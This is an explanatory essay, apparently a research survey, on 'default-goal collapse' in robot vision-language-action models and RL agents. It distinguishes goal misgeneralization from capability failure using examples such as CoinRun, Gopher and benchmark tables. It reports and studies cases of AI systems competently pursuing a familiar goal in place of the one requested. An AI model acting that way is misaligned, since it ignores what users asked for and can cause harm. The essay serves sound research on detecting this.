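# Telling default-goal collapse apart from inability to reach held-out goals

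## One failure, several possible causes

Default-goal collapse occurs when a user gives an artificial agent a goal that it never met in training and the agent pursues a familiar goal instead, even though it could reach the new one. This failure is hard to identify because an agent that lacks the skill for the new goal can earn the same low score, and so can an agent whose behaviour does not change with the wording of the request. Most of the recent evidence comes from robots that act on written instructions, where an arm can smoothly carry out the wrong task.

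### Policies, goals and instructions

A policy is the rule an agent uses to pick its next action from what it has observed. Many policies serve one fixed goal, but a goal-conditioned policy takes the goal as a second input, so the same network can pursue different goals. *General agents contain world models* (2025) describes such a policy as a mapping from a history and a goal to an action. *Accelerating Goal-Conditioned RL Algorithms and Research* (2024) writes it as π(a | s, g), the probability of action a given the current observation s and the goal g, where the goal is a state of the world to reach.

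A goal can also be given in words. *Vision-Language-Action Models for Robotics* (Kawaharazuka, Oh and colleagues, 2025) defines a vision-language-action model (VLA) as a system that requires images and a natural-language instruction as inputs and directly generates control commands for a robot. This definition excludes systems in which a language model only selects from a set of ready-made skills. Some VLAs take goals in more than one form. The open-source model Octo, for example, accepts written instructions and pictures of the desired result. A model has to infer more from words than from a target state. According to *Vision Language Action (VLA) Models for Unmanned Aerial Robotics and Bimanual Manipulation* (2026), an instruction specifies the goal state only implicitly, and the task is complete when the world matches the intent of the words.

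Engineers train these policies on recorded demonstrations or by trial and error. The training distribution is the range of scenes and goals the agent meets in training, and how often it meets each. Anything drawn from a different range, or in different proportions, is out of distribution. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) point out in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* that developers often cannot collect training data that matches what the agent will face in use, so some mismatch is normal.

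Researchers create held-out goals by deliberately making test goals differ from training goals. In *Equivariant Goal Conditioned Contrastive Reinforcement Learning* (2025), the experimenters drew training goals from one quadrant of a robot's workspace and test goals from the whole workspace. Both learning methods they compared did worse than when training had covered the whole workspace. A goal can also be held out in one scene even if the robot met it elsewhere during earlier training. Fang, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *When Vision Overrides Language*, describe scenes that permit many tasks, of which demonstrators recorded only a few. Those few are the familiar goals, and the rest are held out in that scene.

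### An invented robot

In this hypothetical example, engineers train a robot arm to follow written instructions, and most of their demonstrations show it fetching a red box. A tester then puts a red box and a green box on the table and types "fetch the green box". In 100 trials, the robot fetches the green box 20 times, the red box 60 times and nothing 20 times. At least three different causes could produce these results.

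The unskilled robot heads for the green box in every trial, but the box is wider than those it trained on and slips out of the gripper in 80 of them. In 60 of those 80 trials, the robot then grabs the red box next to the green one, and in the other 20, it runs out of time. The tester records only which box arrives.

The uninformed robot can lift either box, but the word "green" doesn't affect its movements. It acts as if the instruction were "fetch the box", and because of its training it tends to go for the red one. It would produce the same 20, 60 and 20 if the tester typed "red" or "blue".

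The defaulting robot can also lift the green box, and it does register the word "green". When only the green box is on the table, the robot fetches it almost every time. When both boxes are in view, it mostly goes for the red one, delivering it 60 times and dropping it 20 times.

The uninformed robot may look far-fetched, since its engineers trained it on instructions. But a policy can fit its training data well without using them. *APT* (2026) gives the argument in terms of entropy, a measure of uncertainty. Write v for what the robot sees, ℓ for the instruction and a for the action. The information that the instruction adds about the action, once the robot has seen the scene, is

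I(a; ℓ | v) = H(ℓ | v) − H(ℓ | v, a) ≤ H(ℓ | v).

H(ℓ | v) is the uncertainty about the instruction that remains after looking at the scene. If it is at most a small ε, the best policy that looks only at the scene has a training loss within ε of the best policy that also uses the words. Suppose that 95 of every 100 demonstrations in a room carry one instruction and five carry another. Then H(ℓ | v) is about 0.29 bits, compared with one bit for an even split, and ignoring the instruction raises the average training loss by no more than that. *APT* adds that training tends towards the scene-only policy because it is simpler. That does not follow from the inequality, which shows only that ignoring the words adds little to the training loss.

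Experiments in *LangForce* (Lian, Yu and colleagues, 2026) fit this argument. They compared a VLA trained with the instructions masked out to a normally trained one on LIBERO, a widely used set of simulated manipulation tasks. When each scene had only one task, the policy trained without instructions did almost as well as the normal one or better, scoring 99.6% against 98.8% on the Object tasks. On the Goal tasks, where several instructions share a scene, it scored 9.8% against 97.4%. High scores on the Object tasks are therefore poor evidence that a policy uses its instructions.

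### What the counts can show

A success rate of 20% fits all three invented robots because it doesn't record what happened in the 80 failures. In *When Instructions Retrieve Trajectories*, Chen, Hou and colleagues (2026) likewise object that success rates show where a policy fails but not what it does instead. They compared 381 test runs of π0.5, a VLA from Physical Intelligence, with the behaviour in its demonstrations. In 69% of the runs, the arm followed a familiar behaviour, either the original task, another demonstrated task or a hybrid. In 27% it followed the changed request at least approximately, and in only 4% did it show no coherent movement. The 69% is, if anything, low, because in some of the tests the familiar behaviour could still have been correct. Without those tests, the share was 87% of 291 runs.

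Failures can be split this way without a robot. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) gave maze agents pairs of objects to choose between, ran 100 episodes per pair, and recorded how often the agent reached each object first and how often it reached neither within 200 steps. These agents had learned to seek particular objects and received no goal as an input, so their choices were preferences, not disobedience. The choices were consistent enough that scores fitted to some of the pairs predicted which object the agents chose more often in about 90% of the pairs left out of the fit.

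The closest real parallel to the invented robot comes from Jiang, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Encoded but Not in Control*. They kept each scene the same but changed the instruction to name another object that the robot could see and reach. They counted committed approaches separately from completed tasks for two VLAs (π0.5 and Nvidia's GR00T N1.7) and two world-action models, which also learn to predict how the scene will change.

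| Policy and setting | Approached requested object | Completed requested task | Approached original object | Completed original task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5, simulation | 13.0% | 11.5% | 86.5% | 69.5% |
| GR00T N1.7, simulation | 1.3% | 0.5% | 96.5% | 90.9% |
| FastWAM, simulation | 0.5% | 0.0% | 98.3% | 95.0% |
| LingBot-VA, simulation | 1.8% | 1.3% | 96.3% | 84.4% |
| π0.5, real robot | 10.8% | 5.8% | 80.8% | 74.2% |
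| GR00T N1.7, real robot | 4.2% | 3.3% | 94.2% | 90.8% |

Counting approaches helps narrow down the cause. The unskilled robot would approach the green box 100 times and complete the task 20 times. The simulated π0.5 rarely approaches the requested object but completes most of the approaches it makes, so the problem is which object the arm heads for, before any grasp. The completed trials may have been the easy ones. The count makes the unskilled robot much less likely, but it doesn't distinguish the uninformed robot from the defaulting one.

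The tester of the invented robot has only the record of which box arrived. The 60 red fetches show that the camera, arm and gripper work, and a general breakdown would more likely have left the robot empty-handed. In each error, the robot also brought the box that training favoured. A defaulting robot would behave this way, so defaulting is a reasonable first guess. But the fetches do not show that the robot can lift the green box, or that the word "green" had any effect.

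The 20 green fetches are not conclusive either, because some or all may be luck. Langosco and colleagues had this problem with a video-game agent that had learned to run to the end of a level and often missed a coin placed elsewhere. They worked out how often an agent that could not see the coin would run into it by accident, and used that rate as a baseline. The uninformed robot fetches green 20 times whatever colour the tester names, so the baseline for that robot is 20%.

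When an arm returns to a familiar place, the instruction may have had almost no influence on it or a strong but misdirected one, as Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) found with six VLAs in *Seeing Is Not Reaching*. When they moved the requested object and kept the instruction, five of the six models closed the gripper almost exclusively where the object had stood in training. π0.5 usually did so too, but reached the moved object in 42 of 200 episodes. The researchers then kept the scene and requested a different object. Three models still went to the location for the scene's original task. π0, π0-FAST and, in most episodes, π0.5 went to where the *newly requested* object had stood in training. The instruction did steer the arm in those models, but to a remembered location instead of the object in view.

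### Why the cause matters

A developer who sees only the 20% might reasonably try to make the robot more capable. Whether that helps depends on the cause. Ngo, Chan and Mindermann (2022), in *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective*, distinguish capability misgeneralization, where a policy acts incompetently outside its training distribution, from goal misgeneralization, where it competently advances a goal other than the intended one. They consider a policy with two learned parts. A transition model, p(s_t | s_{t−1}, a_{t−1}), predicts the state that an action will lead to. A reward model, p(r_t | s_t), scores the predicted states, and the policy chooses its actions by comparing the scores of possible plans. A better transition model makes the plans work more often, which should reduce capability misgeneralization. But if the reward model has a systematic bias, a better transition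 model can make goal misgeneralization worse, because the policy becomes better at pursuing the wrong goal.

Suppose engineers improve the invented robot's predictions of how boxes slip and tilt in the gripper. If the robot is unskilled, it keeps hold of the green box more often and its success rate rises. If it is defaulting, it stops dropping the red box, and its counts move from 20 green, 60 red and 20 nothing towards 20 green and 80 red. Its success rate stays the same, but it delivers the wrong box up to a third more often.

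Ngo and colleagues offer the two-part policy as an aid to intuition. A VLA that maps images and words straight to movements has no separate reward model for anyone to inspect, so the argument carries over by analogy. There is more direct evidence that remedies depend on causes. Fang and colleagues tried a correction that computes the robot's next movements once with the instruction and once without it, then exaggerates the difference:

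a = a_without + ω (a_with − a_without), with ω greater than 1.

On tests with changed instructions, the stronger version of this method, which uses a separately trained policy for the "without" part, raised π0.5's grounding rate from 30.8% to 46.3%. The grounding rate is the share of trials in which the gripper touches the requested object, whether or not it finishes the task. Success rose from 13.2% to 21.7%. The method suits a robot like the defaulting one, but it would not help the uninformed robot, because the difference between the two computations would contain no information about colour to exaggerate. Fang and colleagues acknowledge that this kind of guidance cannot supply a skill the policy lacks.

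The cause also affects how much harm to expect. Langosco and colleagues argue that goal misgeneralization might be the more dangerous failure, since a capable agent with a wrong goal can use its capabilities to cause very bad outcomes, while an incompetent agent causes only accidents. But *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) warns that the two kinds of failure are often hard to distinguish in practice, partly because a wrong goal may itself lead to a failure of capability.

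### Names for the behaviour

"Default-goal collapse" means that an agent pursued a familiar goal when it could have reached the one it was given. The term doesn't specify the mechanism. Robotics papers report similar behaviour under other names. Fang and colleagues use "counterfactual failures" for cases in which a VLA receives a feasible but little-practised instruction and falls back on a well-learned task, or on objects that were frequent in training. Given such instructions, the VLA π0.5 completed the original training task in 60.9% of trials and the requested one in 13.2%. For the VLA OpenVLA-OFT, the figures were 78.6% and 0.4%.

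Fang and colleagues and Lian and colleagues both use the term "vision shortcut", which also suggests a cause: the policy infers its task from the scene, and the instruction has too little influence to change it. This explanation fits the uninformed robot at least as well as the defaulting one. It does not fit every case, because Chen and colleagues found that changing the instruction often made π0.5 switch to a different demonstrated task, which would be very unlikely if the instruction had no effect.

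None of these names can replace "default-goal collapse", because a counterfactual failure or a vision shortcut can occur whether or not the robot could have done what it was told. Jiang and colleagues partly controlled for the robot's ability in simulation by choosing objects that were visible, within reach and present in the training set. A separate test is needed to determine whether the arm could have picked up each object on request.

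## Goal misgeneralization and capability misgeneralization

If a robot purposefully fetches the wrong box, whether this counts as goal misgeneralization may depend on whether the robot could have fetched the right one. Researchers use two definitions, both published in 2022, and only one takes that ability into account.

### Purposeful behaviour that earns a low reward

Langosco and colleagues define goal misgeneralization for reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns by trial and error to earn a numerical reward. The *intended objective*, R, is the reward that developers used in training. The *behavioural objective*, R′, is the reward the agent appears to pursue in a new environment. Goal misgeneralization occurs when the agent still acts capably in the new environment but earns little of R because it appears to optimize a different R′. For a goal-conditioned agent, R is the reward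 for reaching the goal the user gave it, and R′ could be the reward for reaching a familiar one.

The formal definition has two conditions. The agent's reward in the new environment must be low, and its trajectories must on average be more probable for something that pursues a goal than for something that merely reacts:

p_agt(τ) > p_dev(τ).

A trajectory, τ, is the sequence of what the agent observed and did. The subscripts stand for "agent" and "device". *Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGregor McGill and Legg, 2018) used these terms to make precise the philosopher Daniel Dennett's distinction between explaining a system by its physical workings and explaining it by its beliefs and desires. Newton's laws explain why a falling stone follows a parabola, while saying that it wants to reach the ground does not. Both kinds of description fit a thermostat about equally well. The network that picks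 moves in the Go program AlphaGo can play strongly just by reacting to the board, without any search. A mechanical description of it would be a huge list of numbers, while "it wants to win" is short and predicts a lot.

Orseau and colleagues turned this comparison into a calculation. An observer watches a triangle move around a small grid with walls and four coloured balloons, and works out whether it is heading for a balloon.

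1. The observer records the triangle's moves.
2. The observer lists the possible devices. A device is a fixed table that gives the next move from two facts, namely what is in the cell ahead and which way the device last moved. With six kinds of cell and four directions, a table has 24 entries, and there are over 10¹⁴ different tables.
3. The observer lists the possible agents, one for each balloon, and works out the best moves towards that balloon from every square. An agent makes these moves apart from some unknown rate of error.
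4. Every device and every agent gives the recorded moves some probability. The average over the devices is p_dev(τ), and the average over the agents is p_agt(τ).
5. If the observer starts with even odds, the probability that the triangle is an agent is p_agt(τ) / (p_agt(τ) + p_dev(τ)).

When the triangle went straight to the magenta balloon, the agent explanation was about 940 times as probable as the device explanation. When it ran in circles for 25 steps, the device explanation was more than 200 million times as probable as the agent explanation. Even an inefficient triangle, which took 66 steps to reach a balloon 36 steps away, counted as an agent at odds of nearly 100,000 to one. Random moves fitted neither explanation well, and the calculation gave a 92% probability of a device.

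Langosco and colleagues checked their definition with the same method on a larger grid, where any accessible square could be the goal. Lower numbers in the middle columns of the table mean a better fit.

| Behaviour | −log p_agt | −log p_dev | Probability of an agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaches the goal in its training position | 5.7 | 20.8 | 0.9999 |
| Goes to the training position after the goal has moved | 14.1 | 30 | 0.9999 |
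| Moves at random unless it meets a memorized path | 72 | 69 | 0.0674 |
| Reaches the goal wherever it is | 10.5 | 30.5 | 0.9999 |

The calculation sorts these cases as intended. But the researchers scripted the four behaviours to match the categories, so the result checks the formula and isn't evidence about trained agents. It does show how to tell a policy that heads for the wrong destination from one that memorized a route. The two look identical if the start and the goal never change. From a new starting point, the first still reaches its destination, but the second doesn't. A robot arm that returns to the spot where an object used to stand could be doing either, and starting the arm from an unusual position would help to show which.

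Taken literally, the formal definition is too broad, because its agent average covers every possible goal, including the intended one. The unskilled robot from the invented example, which keeps dropping the green box, earns a low reward and behaves in a goal-directed way, so it meets both conditions even though it was trying to get the right box. The verbal definition excludes this robot because it requires R′ to differ from R. Langosco and colleagues also give a formula for how probable each goal is given the trajectory, η(R | τ) ∝ p(τ | R) η(R), where η(R) is the weight the observer gave that goal beforehand. The formal definition would exclude such cases if it also required some other goal to be more probable than the intended one.

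Nobody can run this calculation in full outside small grids. Langosco and colleagues acknowledge that it quickly becomes intractable in complex environments and that a sensible prior over goals is hard to define. In their video-game experiments, they instead proposed a behavioural objective for each agent and checked whether the agent's behaviour fitted it.

### Capable of the intended goal

Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, give a definition that applies to any learning system. It rests on two terms:

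- A model is *capable* of task X in setting Y if developers can quickly tune it to do X well in Y, relative to teaching a model X from scratch. Tuning can mean rewriting the prompt or training on a small amount of extra data. They describe this definition as provisional.
- A model's behaviour is *consistent with a goal* to do X in Y if it already does X well in Y, without any tuning.

Goal misgeneralization occurs if, in the test setting, the model has the capabilities that the intended goal requires, but its behaviour is consistent with some other goal and not the intended one. If the model lacks those capabilities in the test setting, Shah and colleagues call the result a capability generalization failure.

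Their simplest example has no neural network. A program books flights for Alice by scoring each one on its cost, its number of stops and whether it flies at night. Alice dislikes all three, stops most of all, so her true weights are −1, −5 and −3. The program searches for weights that reproduce her past choices and settles on 1, −5 and 2. These fit perfectly because avoiding stops outweighed everything else in those choices. From a new set of flights, the program picks the worst one for her, since its weights favour expensive night flights. Developers could fix this by changing the three weights, so the program is capable of choosing what Alice wants. It isn't capable of finding the trip with the fewest daytime flights, because none of its three features measures that.

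"Consistent with a goal" describes what a model does in a setting. Shah and colleagues state that the model need not represent the goal internally or want to pursue it. One behaviour can be consistent with several goals. Every model is perfect at doing exactly what it does, so the idea would be empty if any goal counted. For their examples, they therefore required a non-trivial task on which the model scores near the optimum. Similarly, a robot's "preference" for the red box can simply mean that it reliably goes for the red box when both boxes are within reach.

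Both definitions also depend on what the developers intended. Langosco and colleagues trained a maze agent to reach a yellow line, then gave it a choice between a yellow gem and a red line. It went for the gem 89% of the time. This is a failure only if the developers wanted the agent to seek lines rather than yellow things, and its training was consistent with either goal. This ambiguity is usually less of a problem with a goal-conditioned agent, because the user states the goal.

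### Which skills survived in the classic cases

The standard examples of goal misgeneralization date from 2022 or shortly before, and they are poor evidence of how often current systems fail this way. But they show how hard it can be to establish that an agent kept the skill it needed.

Langosco and colleagues trained their agent on CoinRun, a video game in which a character starts at the left of a level, dodges enemies and obstacles, and earns 10 points for reaching a coin. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end. When it was placed elsewhere, the agent ran past it. The agent clearly kept its ability to run, jump and avoid enemies, and reaching a coin in the middle of a level requires much the same moves. It is less clear that the agent could still recognize the coin, and Langosco and colleagues say that it might not recognize one in an unfamiliar position. When Shah and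 colleagues repeated the experiment with an invisible coin, their agent's reward stayed nearly the same, which suggests that it had been collecting coins by accident.

Small changes to the training levels produced agents that went for the coin. Langosco and colleagues saw a large improvement when they placed the coin at random in just 2% of training levels. Shah and colleagues found that varying its position within the last fifth of the level was enough for an agent to find coins anywhere. These agents trained on the more varied levels from the start, so the results don't prove that the original agent could be quickly tuned to seek the coin. They make it plausible, though, because agents of the same design learned to seek the coin with a small change in their training data.

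CoinRun also illustrates why a behavioural definition is useful. The agent had two parts, an "actor" that chose moves and a "critic" that estimated the reward still to come. The critic's estimate was highest next to the wall at the end of the level, and a visible coin made no significant difference to it. But when the researchers let the character pass through the wall, the character ran on through all 114 times it got there. Looking inside the agent for a single goal would therefore have turned up two candidates, because the critic's values fitted "reach the wall" and the actor's moves fitted "go right".

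For comparison, Langosco and colleagues included a capability failure in the slides for their 2022 conference talk. In that example, they changed the contrast of the images the agent received but not the game itself. In their paper, they count a run as a capability failure when the character dies or gets stuck and so reaches neither the coin nor the end of the level. An agent that can't get through the level gives no evidence that it prefers the end to the coin.

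The second case comes from *Learning Robust Real-Time Cultural Transmission without Human Data* (2022), by the Cultural General Intelligence Team. Its agent moves through a simulated 3D world and must visit coloured spheres in an order it isn't told. It gains a point for each correct sphere and loses a point for each wrong one. The reverse order also counts, so with five spheres a random guess at the order is right one time in 12. In training, an expert bot often visited the spheres correctly, and the agent learned to follow it. The journal version, *Learning few-shot imitation as cultural transmission*, explains that the bot came and went at random so that the agent would learn to remember a route and repeat it alone.

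Shah and colleagues paired the trained agent with an "anti-expert" that visited the spheres in a wrong order. The agent avoided the obstacles but followed the anti-expert from sphere to sphere, and did far worse than a random policy even though it received its past reward as an observation. When they turned the agent's view of the world upside down, it got stuck near the top of the map and did nothing coherent. They call the first result goal misgeneralization and the second capability misgeneralization.

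The agent had clearly kept its ability to get around and to follow a partner. But when the partner is an anti-expert, the intended goal requires the agent to respond to lost points by leaving the bot and working out the order through trial and error. There is evidence that it could not do this. The team that built the agent tested it without a bot, and it failed to solve the task. An agent of the same design did learn to find the order alone, but only when it trained in a small, flat world with four spheres. It never learned to do so when the team made the worlds larger as the agent improved. The agent that Shah and colleagues used was trained with a scheme of this second kind.

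The agent may still count as capable in Shah and colleagues' sense. In the small world, agents learned to experiment alone only after they had learned to follow, and agents that trained with no expert failed to solve even part of a harder version of the task. An agent that can already follow might therefore learn to experiment much faster than a new one. Shah and colleagues ran the agent with different partners but did no tuning, so they didn't check the condition that sets their definition apart.

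The upside-down view raises a different problem for their definition. Brief training on flipped observations might restore the agent's old performance much sooner than training from scratch would. If so, the agent was capable all along, and "capability misgeneralization" is an odd name for its failure. The failure still wouldn't be goal misgeneralization, because getting stuck isn't consistent with any other meaningful goal. The same applies to CoinRun with altered contrast. In practice, people tend to apply the capability label when behaviour becomes incoherent, whether or not the agent has lost the underlying skill.

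The third case involves Gopher, a language model with 280 billion parameters. Shah and colleagues gave it a prompt with ten worked examples in which a computer asks the user for the value of each letter in an expression such as x + y − 3, then evaluates the expression. Every example had exactly two unknowns. Gopher also handled expressions with one or three unknowns. When there were none, as in 6 + 2, it tended to ask "What's 6?" and answer 8 after the user replied "6", even though the prompt said that the computer provides the value when it knows all the variables. This behaviour is consistent with a goal of asking at least one question before answering.

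Of the three systems, Gopher comes closest to showing the skill the intended goal requires. The user's reply adds no information, so the model did the sum from what it had at the start. Its arithmetic wasn't perfect, and in one transcript it gave −4 as the value of 6 + (−4). But it needs no new ability to leave out the pointless question. This would also be easy to check under Shah and colleagues' definition, because they count a change of prompt as tuning. One could add a worked example with no unknowns to the prompt and see whether the questions stop.

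### When the agent could not have reached the intended goal

Suppose the invented robot now has a gripper too narrow for the green box. When asked for the green box, it goes straight to the red one, picks it up neatly and delivers it in every trial. Brief tuning would not enable it to lift the green box.

Under Langosco and colleagues' definition, this is goal misgeneralization because the robot earns no reward for the requested goal and its movements make sense as an attempt to fetch the red box. Under Shah and colleagues' definition, it is a capability failure because the robot was not capable of the intended goal. They say that requiring the system to be capable of the intended goal makes their definition more precise about the situations that concern them.

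Both verdicts have merit. Langosco and colleagues' definition seems better for judging harm, since a machine that purposefully does the wrong thing can do the same damage whether or not it could have done the right thing. The sphere-visiting agent, for example, lost just as many points following the anti-expert whether or not it could have found the order alone. But the missing ability matters for repair, because an engineer who corrects only the robot's choice of box will end up with a robot that reaches for the green box and can't lift it.

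But "capability failure" describes only part of what went wrong with the narrow-gripper robot. It never reached for the green box, so none of its trials failed because of the gripper. Even with a wider gripper, it may well keep fetching the red box. The tester needs to record what the robot pursued separately from what it could have reached.

The term "default-goal collapse" follows Shah and colleagues in requiring that the agent could have reached the goal. It is stricter than their definition because competence here means that the agent can reach the goal under stated conditions, while their "capable" also covers what the agent could soon learn. The difference matters because brief tuning may teach the agent a new skill as well as reveal one it already had.

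Neither definition separates the uninformed robot, which doesn't register the word "green", from the defaulting robot, which registers it but goes for the red box anyway. Both robots pursue the red box purposefully and earn a low score. Both can lift the green box, and a little training on colour words might get the uninformed robot to fetch it on request. The same problem arises with the CoinRun agent, which both teams treat as a case of goal misgeneralization, though it may never have registered the coin.

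### The objection that the two are hard to separate

In *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI*, Rose Hadshar uses an image classifier for skin tumours to show why the two failures are often hard to distinguish. In its training images, malignant tumours were more likely to appear next to a ruler, and the classifier learned to use the ruler. Given more varied images, it fails to predict which tumours are malignant. One could say that it competently pursues the wrong goal of finding rulers, or that it can't diagnose tumours.

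Shah and colleagues list the same classifier as a case of goal misgeneralization and credit it with the capability of "image feature detection". This capability is weak evidence for their classification, since a system needs to detect features to diagnose a tumour, but finding a ruler doesn't show that it can recognize malignant tissue. Hadshar also quotes an interview with Victoria Krakovna, one of Shah's co-authors, who agreed that the two failures can be hard to distinguish. Langosco and colleagues concede this for supervised learning, where a system learns from labelled examples, as this classifier did. They think the distinction is clearer in reinforcement learning, where capabilities roughly correspond to an understanding of how the environment works and goals to the reward function.

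Part of the difficulty is how "capability" is defined. If it just means success at the intended task, every case of goal misgeneralization is also a capability failure. Shah and colleagues avoid this by treating ability as something to measure separately from performance. One could test the tumour classifier by retraining it briefly on images without rulers and comparing its progress with that of a new network. Rapid improvement would suggest that it already had the skill and was using it to find rulers. Neither Shah and colleagues nor Hadshar report such a test, so their evidence doesn't settle whether the classifier's failure was one of goal or capability.

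Hadshar's second worry is that researchers can observe only how a system behaves, so they can't know what goal it has learned, if any. She replies that if a sufficiently capable system behaves as though it had the wrong goal, it is functionally misaligned, whatever its internal representations look like. Since both definitions concern behaviour, I think this reply works for deciding which label applies. It helps less with prediction, because two mechanisms that behave alike in one test can behave differently in the next. In CoinRun, for example, "go right" and "reach the wall" predicted the same moves until the researchers let the character through the wall.

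She also finds the overlap reassuring, because if badly misgeneralized goals come with capability failures, developers are unlikely to deploy such systems. This holds only if the failures show up before deployment. The tumour classifier, for example, would pass any test in which rulers still appeared with malignant tumours.

Goal-conditioned agents are easier to diagnose than a classifier with a single task because a tester can observe their ability and their choice in separate trials. For example, a tester can ask a robot for the green box when it is the only box on the table, then ask again with a red box beside it. The closest equivalent for the sphere-visiting agent is to leave it alone with the spheres, so that it has nothing to follow. The agent failed this trial when its developers ran it.

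## Competence probes in familiar settings

A failure counts as default-goal collapse only if the agent could have reached the goal, so the tester needs evidence of that ability from outside the failed trials. A competence probe provides it by testing the agent's skills in settings where little else could cause a failure. The tester can run one in four main ways: ask for familiar goals in familiar scenes, ask for the held-out goal after removing the familiar object, make the policy respond more strongly to the goal without further training, or train the policy briefly on a few examples.

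The three invented robots would respond as follows:

| Probe | Unskilled robot | Uninformed robot | Defaulting robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ask for the red box when it is the only box | Fetches it | Fetches it | Fetches it |
| Ask for the green box when it is the only box | Usually drops it | Fetches it | Fetches it |
| Strengthen the effect of the words "green box" | Still drops it | Behaves as before | Fetches it more often |
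| Train on a few green-box demonstrations | Improves if it can learn the grip quickly | May improve | May improve |

Removing the red box identifies the robot that lacks the skill. Strengthening the instruction distinguishes the uninformed robot from the one that falls back on its default goal, though the results of both tests are less clear with real policies.

### Familiar goals in familiar scenes

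The simplest probe repeats the training tasks. If the robot fails these, something is wrong with its camera, controller or training, and its failures on held-out goals are not evidence of a preference. If it passes, the equipment works and the policy can carry out those movements from those starting positions.

Success in a familiar setting doesn't show that a robot can reach a goal when someone names it. Lian and colleagues compared VLAs trained with and without instructions on 24 tasks from RoboCasa, a simulated kitchen benchmark. The VLA trained without instructions succeeded in 44.6% of trials, compared with 47.8% for the one trained with them. The VLA trained without instructions had learned which movements go with which scene, and its successes can't reflect an ability to reach named goals because it had never received the name of a goal.

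That experiment shows that a habit tied to the scene is enough for a good score. It doesn't show that the normally trained copy relied on such a habit. Fang and colleagues tested this more directly by taking models that had trained with instructions and withholding the instructions at test time. Their results on LIBERO's four suites of tasks were:

| Model | Success with instructions | Success without | Success without, Goal suite only |
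|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | 97.1% | 69.1% | 10.0% |
| π0.5 | 96.9% | 51.7% | 10.2% |
| π0 | 94.2% | 18.5% | 3.4% |

OpenVLA-OFT kept more than two thirds of its success when it was given no language instruction. Its success rate in the Object suite fell only from 98.4% to 98.2%. In the Goal suite, where all ten tasks share one scene, OpenVLA-OFT and π0.5 each scored about 10%, the score a policy would get by performing the same task every time.

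The low score for π0 is harder to interpret because a missing instruction is an unfamiliar input, and that unfamiliarity could cause part of the drop, rather than π0's reliance on the instruction. The score also depends on how the instruction is withheld. Li (2025), in *VLAs are Confined yet Capable of Generalizing to Novel Instructions*, found that π0 completed 28% of the Object tasks when blank spaces replaced the instruction, but 11% when the model couldn't attend to any text.

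A familiar-goal score is therefore more useful alongside the score for the same tasks without instructions. π0.5 completes 98.0% of the Goal tasks with instructions and 10.2% without them, so the instruction clearly helps it choose among ten familiar tasks in the same scene. Its score on the Object suite could not establish this.

Even so, a model can choose among ten familiar instructions without understanding them. Jiang, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *What Are We Actually Benchmarking in Robot Manipulation?*, built a small model of about 90 million parameters with no language component. In place of each instruction, it looked up a learned code for the task's number. It scored 98.8% on the Goal suite, 99.0% on Spatial, 100% on Object and 92.4% on Long, a suite of longer tasks. They tuned it separately for each suite and reported the best of several saved versions, which inflates its scores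 a little. An eleventh instruction would have no code, so near-perfect performance on familiar goals doesn't show that a model has any way to take in a held-out one.

Jiang, Tan and colleagues compare this to passing a written driving test by memorizing the answer key. The pass isn't evidence of driving ability, though other people who passed may drive well. They also found that the small model fell well short of the best published results on harder benchmarks. It scored 18.8% on their RoboCasa tasks, where the best result was 79.2%, and 60.4% on RoboTwin 2.0, a two-armed benchmark, where the best was 95.8%. But Lian and colleagues' larger model did nearly as well on RoboCasa without instructions as with them, so a benchmark can demand real skill at handling objects without requiring the robot to use its instructions.

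A robot that passes in the usual scene may also lack the skill to pick up the same object from the other side of the table. Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) point out in *LIBERO-PRO* that LIBERO's test tasks use the same instructions, objects and goals as its training tasks, with only very small shifts in the objects' starting positions. When they moved the target further, the success rates of π0 and an older VLA, OpenVLA, fell to zero beyond 0.2 simulator units. The success rate of π0.5 did not fall that far until about 0.4.

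For a held-out goal made of familiar parts, a tester can run this probe on each part. This is useful, but passing on every part doesn't show that a policy can reach the whole goal. In one example from Zhou and colleagues, a policy could put a bowl on a stove and could turn the stove on, but consistently failed when told to do both in one instruction. Li describes policies that can put cream cheese in a bowl and put the bowl on a cabinet, but can't put the cream cheese on the cabinet. The policies in both examples may lack the separate ability to combine the two skills.

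Some benchmark designers make the handling so easy that a lack of skill is unlikely to explain a failure. *RoboFollow* (2026) uses simple shapes, short tasks and simple interactions for this reason. *InstructMove* (2026) gives different instructions in the same scene and scores the stages of each attempt separately, since a policy may succeed only because the target is visually obvious, or fail because it grasps the object badly.

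### The held-out goal without its rival

The next probe uses the held-out goal as the instruction but removes the object the agent usually goes for. The largest published test of this kind comes from LIBERO-CF (short for "counterfactual"), a benchmark by Fang and colleagues. They kept LIBERO's scenes and wrote new instructions that a robot could feasibly carry out in them. The benchmark has 50 tasks, with 50 trials per task for each policy.

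Fang and colleagues measure grounding and success twice, once for the requested task, which gives the "faithful" rate, and once for the scene's original training task, which gives the "biased" rate. For π0.5, the results were:

| Suite and type of held-out goal | Touched requested object | Completed requested task | Completed original task |
|---|---|---|---|
| CF-Spatial: an object that used to be background | 39.3% | 24.4% | 56.9% |
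| CF-Object: a different object in the scene | 11.4% | 5.8% | 66.8% |
| CF-Long: several steps with new targets | 51.6% | 15.8% | 50.4% |
| CF-OOD: an object absent from fine-tuning | 20.7% | 6.9% | 69.6% |
| Average | 30.8% | 13.2% | 60.9% |

π0.5 doesn't fail in the same way in every suite. In CF-Spatial, it completed about 62 requested tasks for every 100 trials in which it touched the requested object. In CF-Long, it completed about 31. Choosing the wrong object explains less of the failure in CF-Long, where the robot often touched the requested object but didn't complete the task.

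The tendency to default also varies between policies. X-VLA, a smaller VLA, completed the requested task in 47.6% of CF-Long trials and the original task in 9.1%, but it mostly performed the original task in CF-Spatial and CF-Object. A policy may therefore need a separate probe for each kind of goal.

To see what happened without the familiar object, Fang and colleagues removed it from the CF-Spatial scenes and gave the same instructions again.

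| Policy | Touched requested object, before → after removal | Completed requested task, before → after removal |
|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | 6.8% → 31.9% | 1.1% → 14.4% |
| π0 | 70.9% → 92.7% | 34.4% → 51.1% |
| π0.5 | 39.3% → 68.5% | 24.4% → 54.4% |
| Average | 39.0% → 64.4% | 20.0% → 40.0% |

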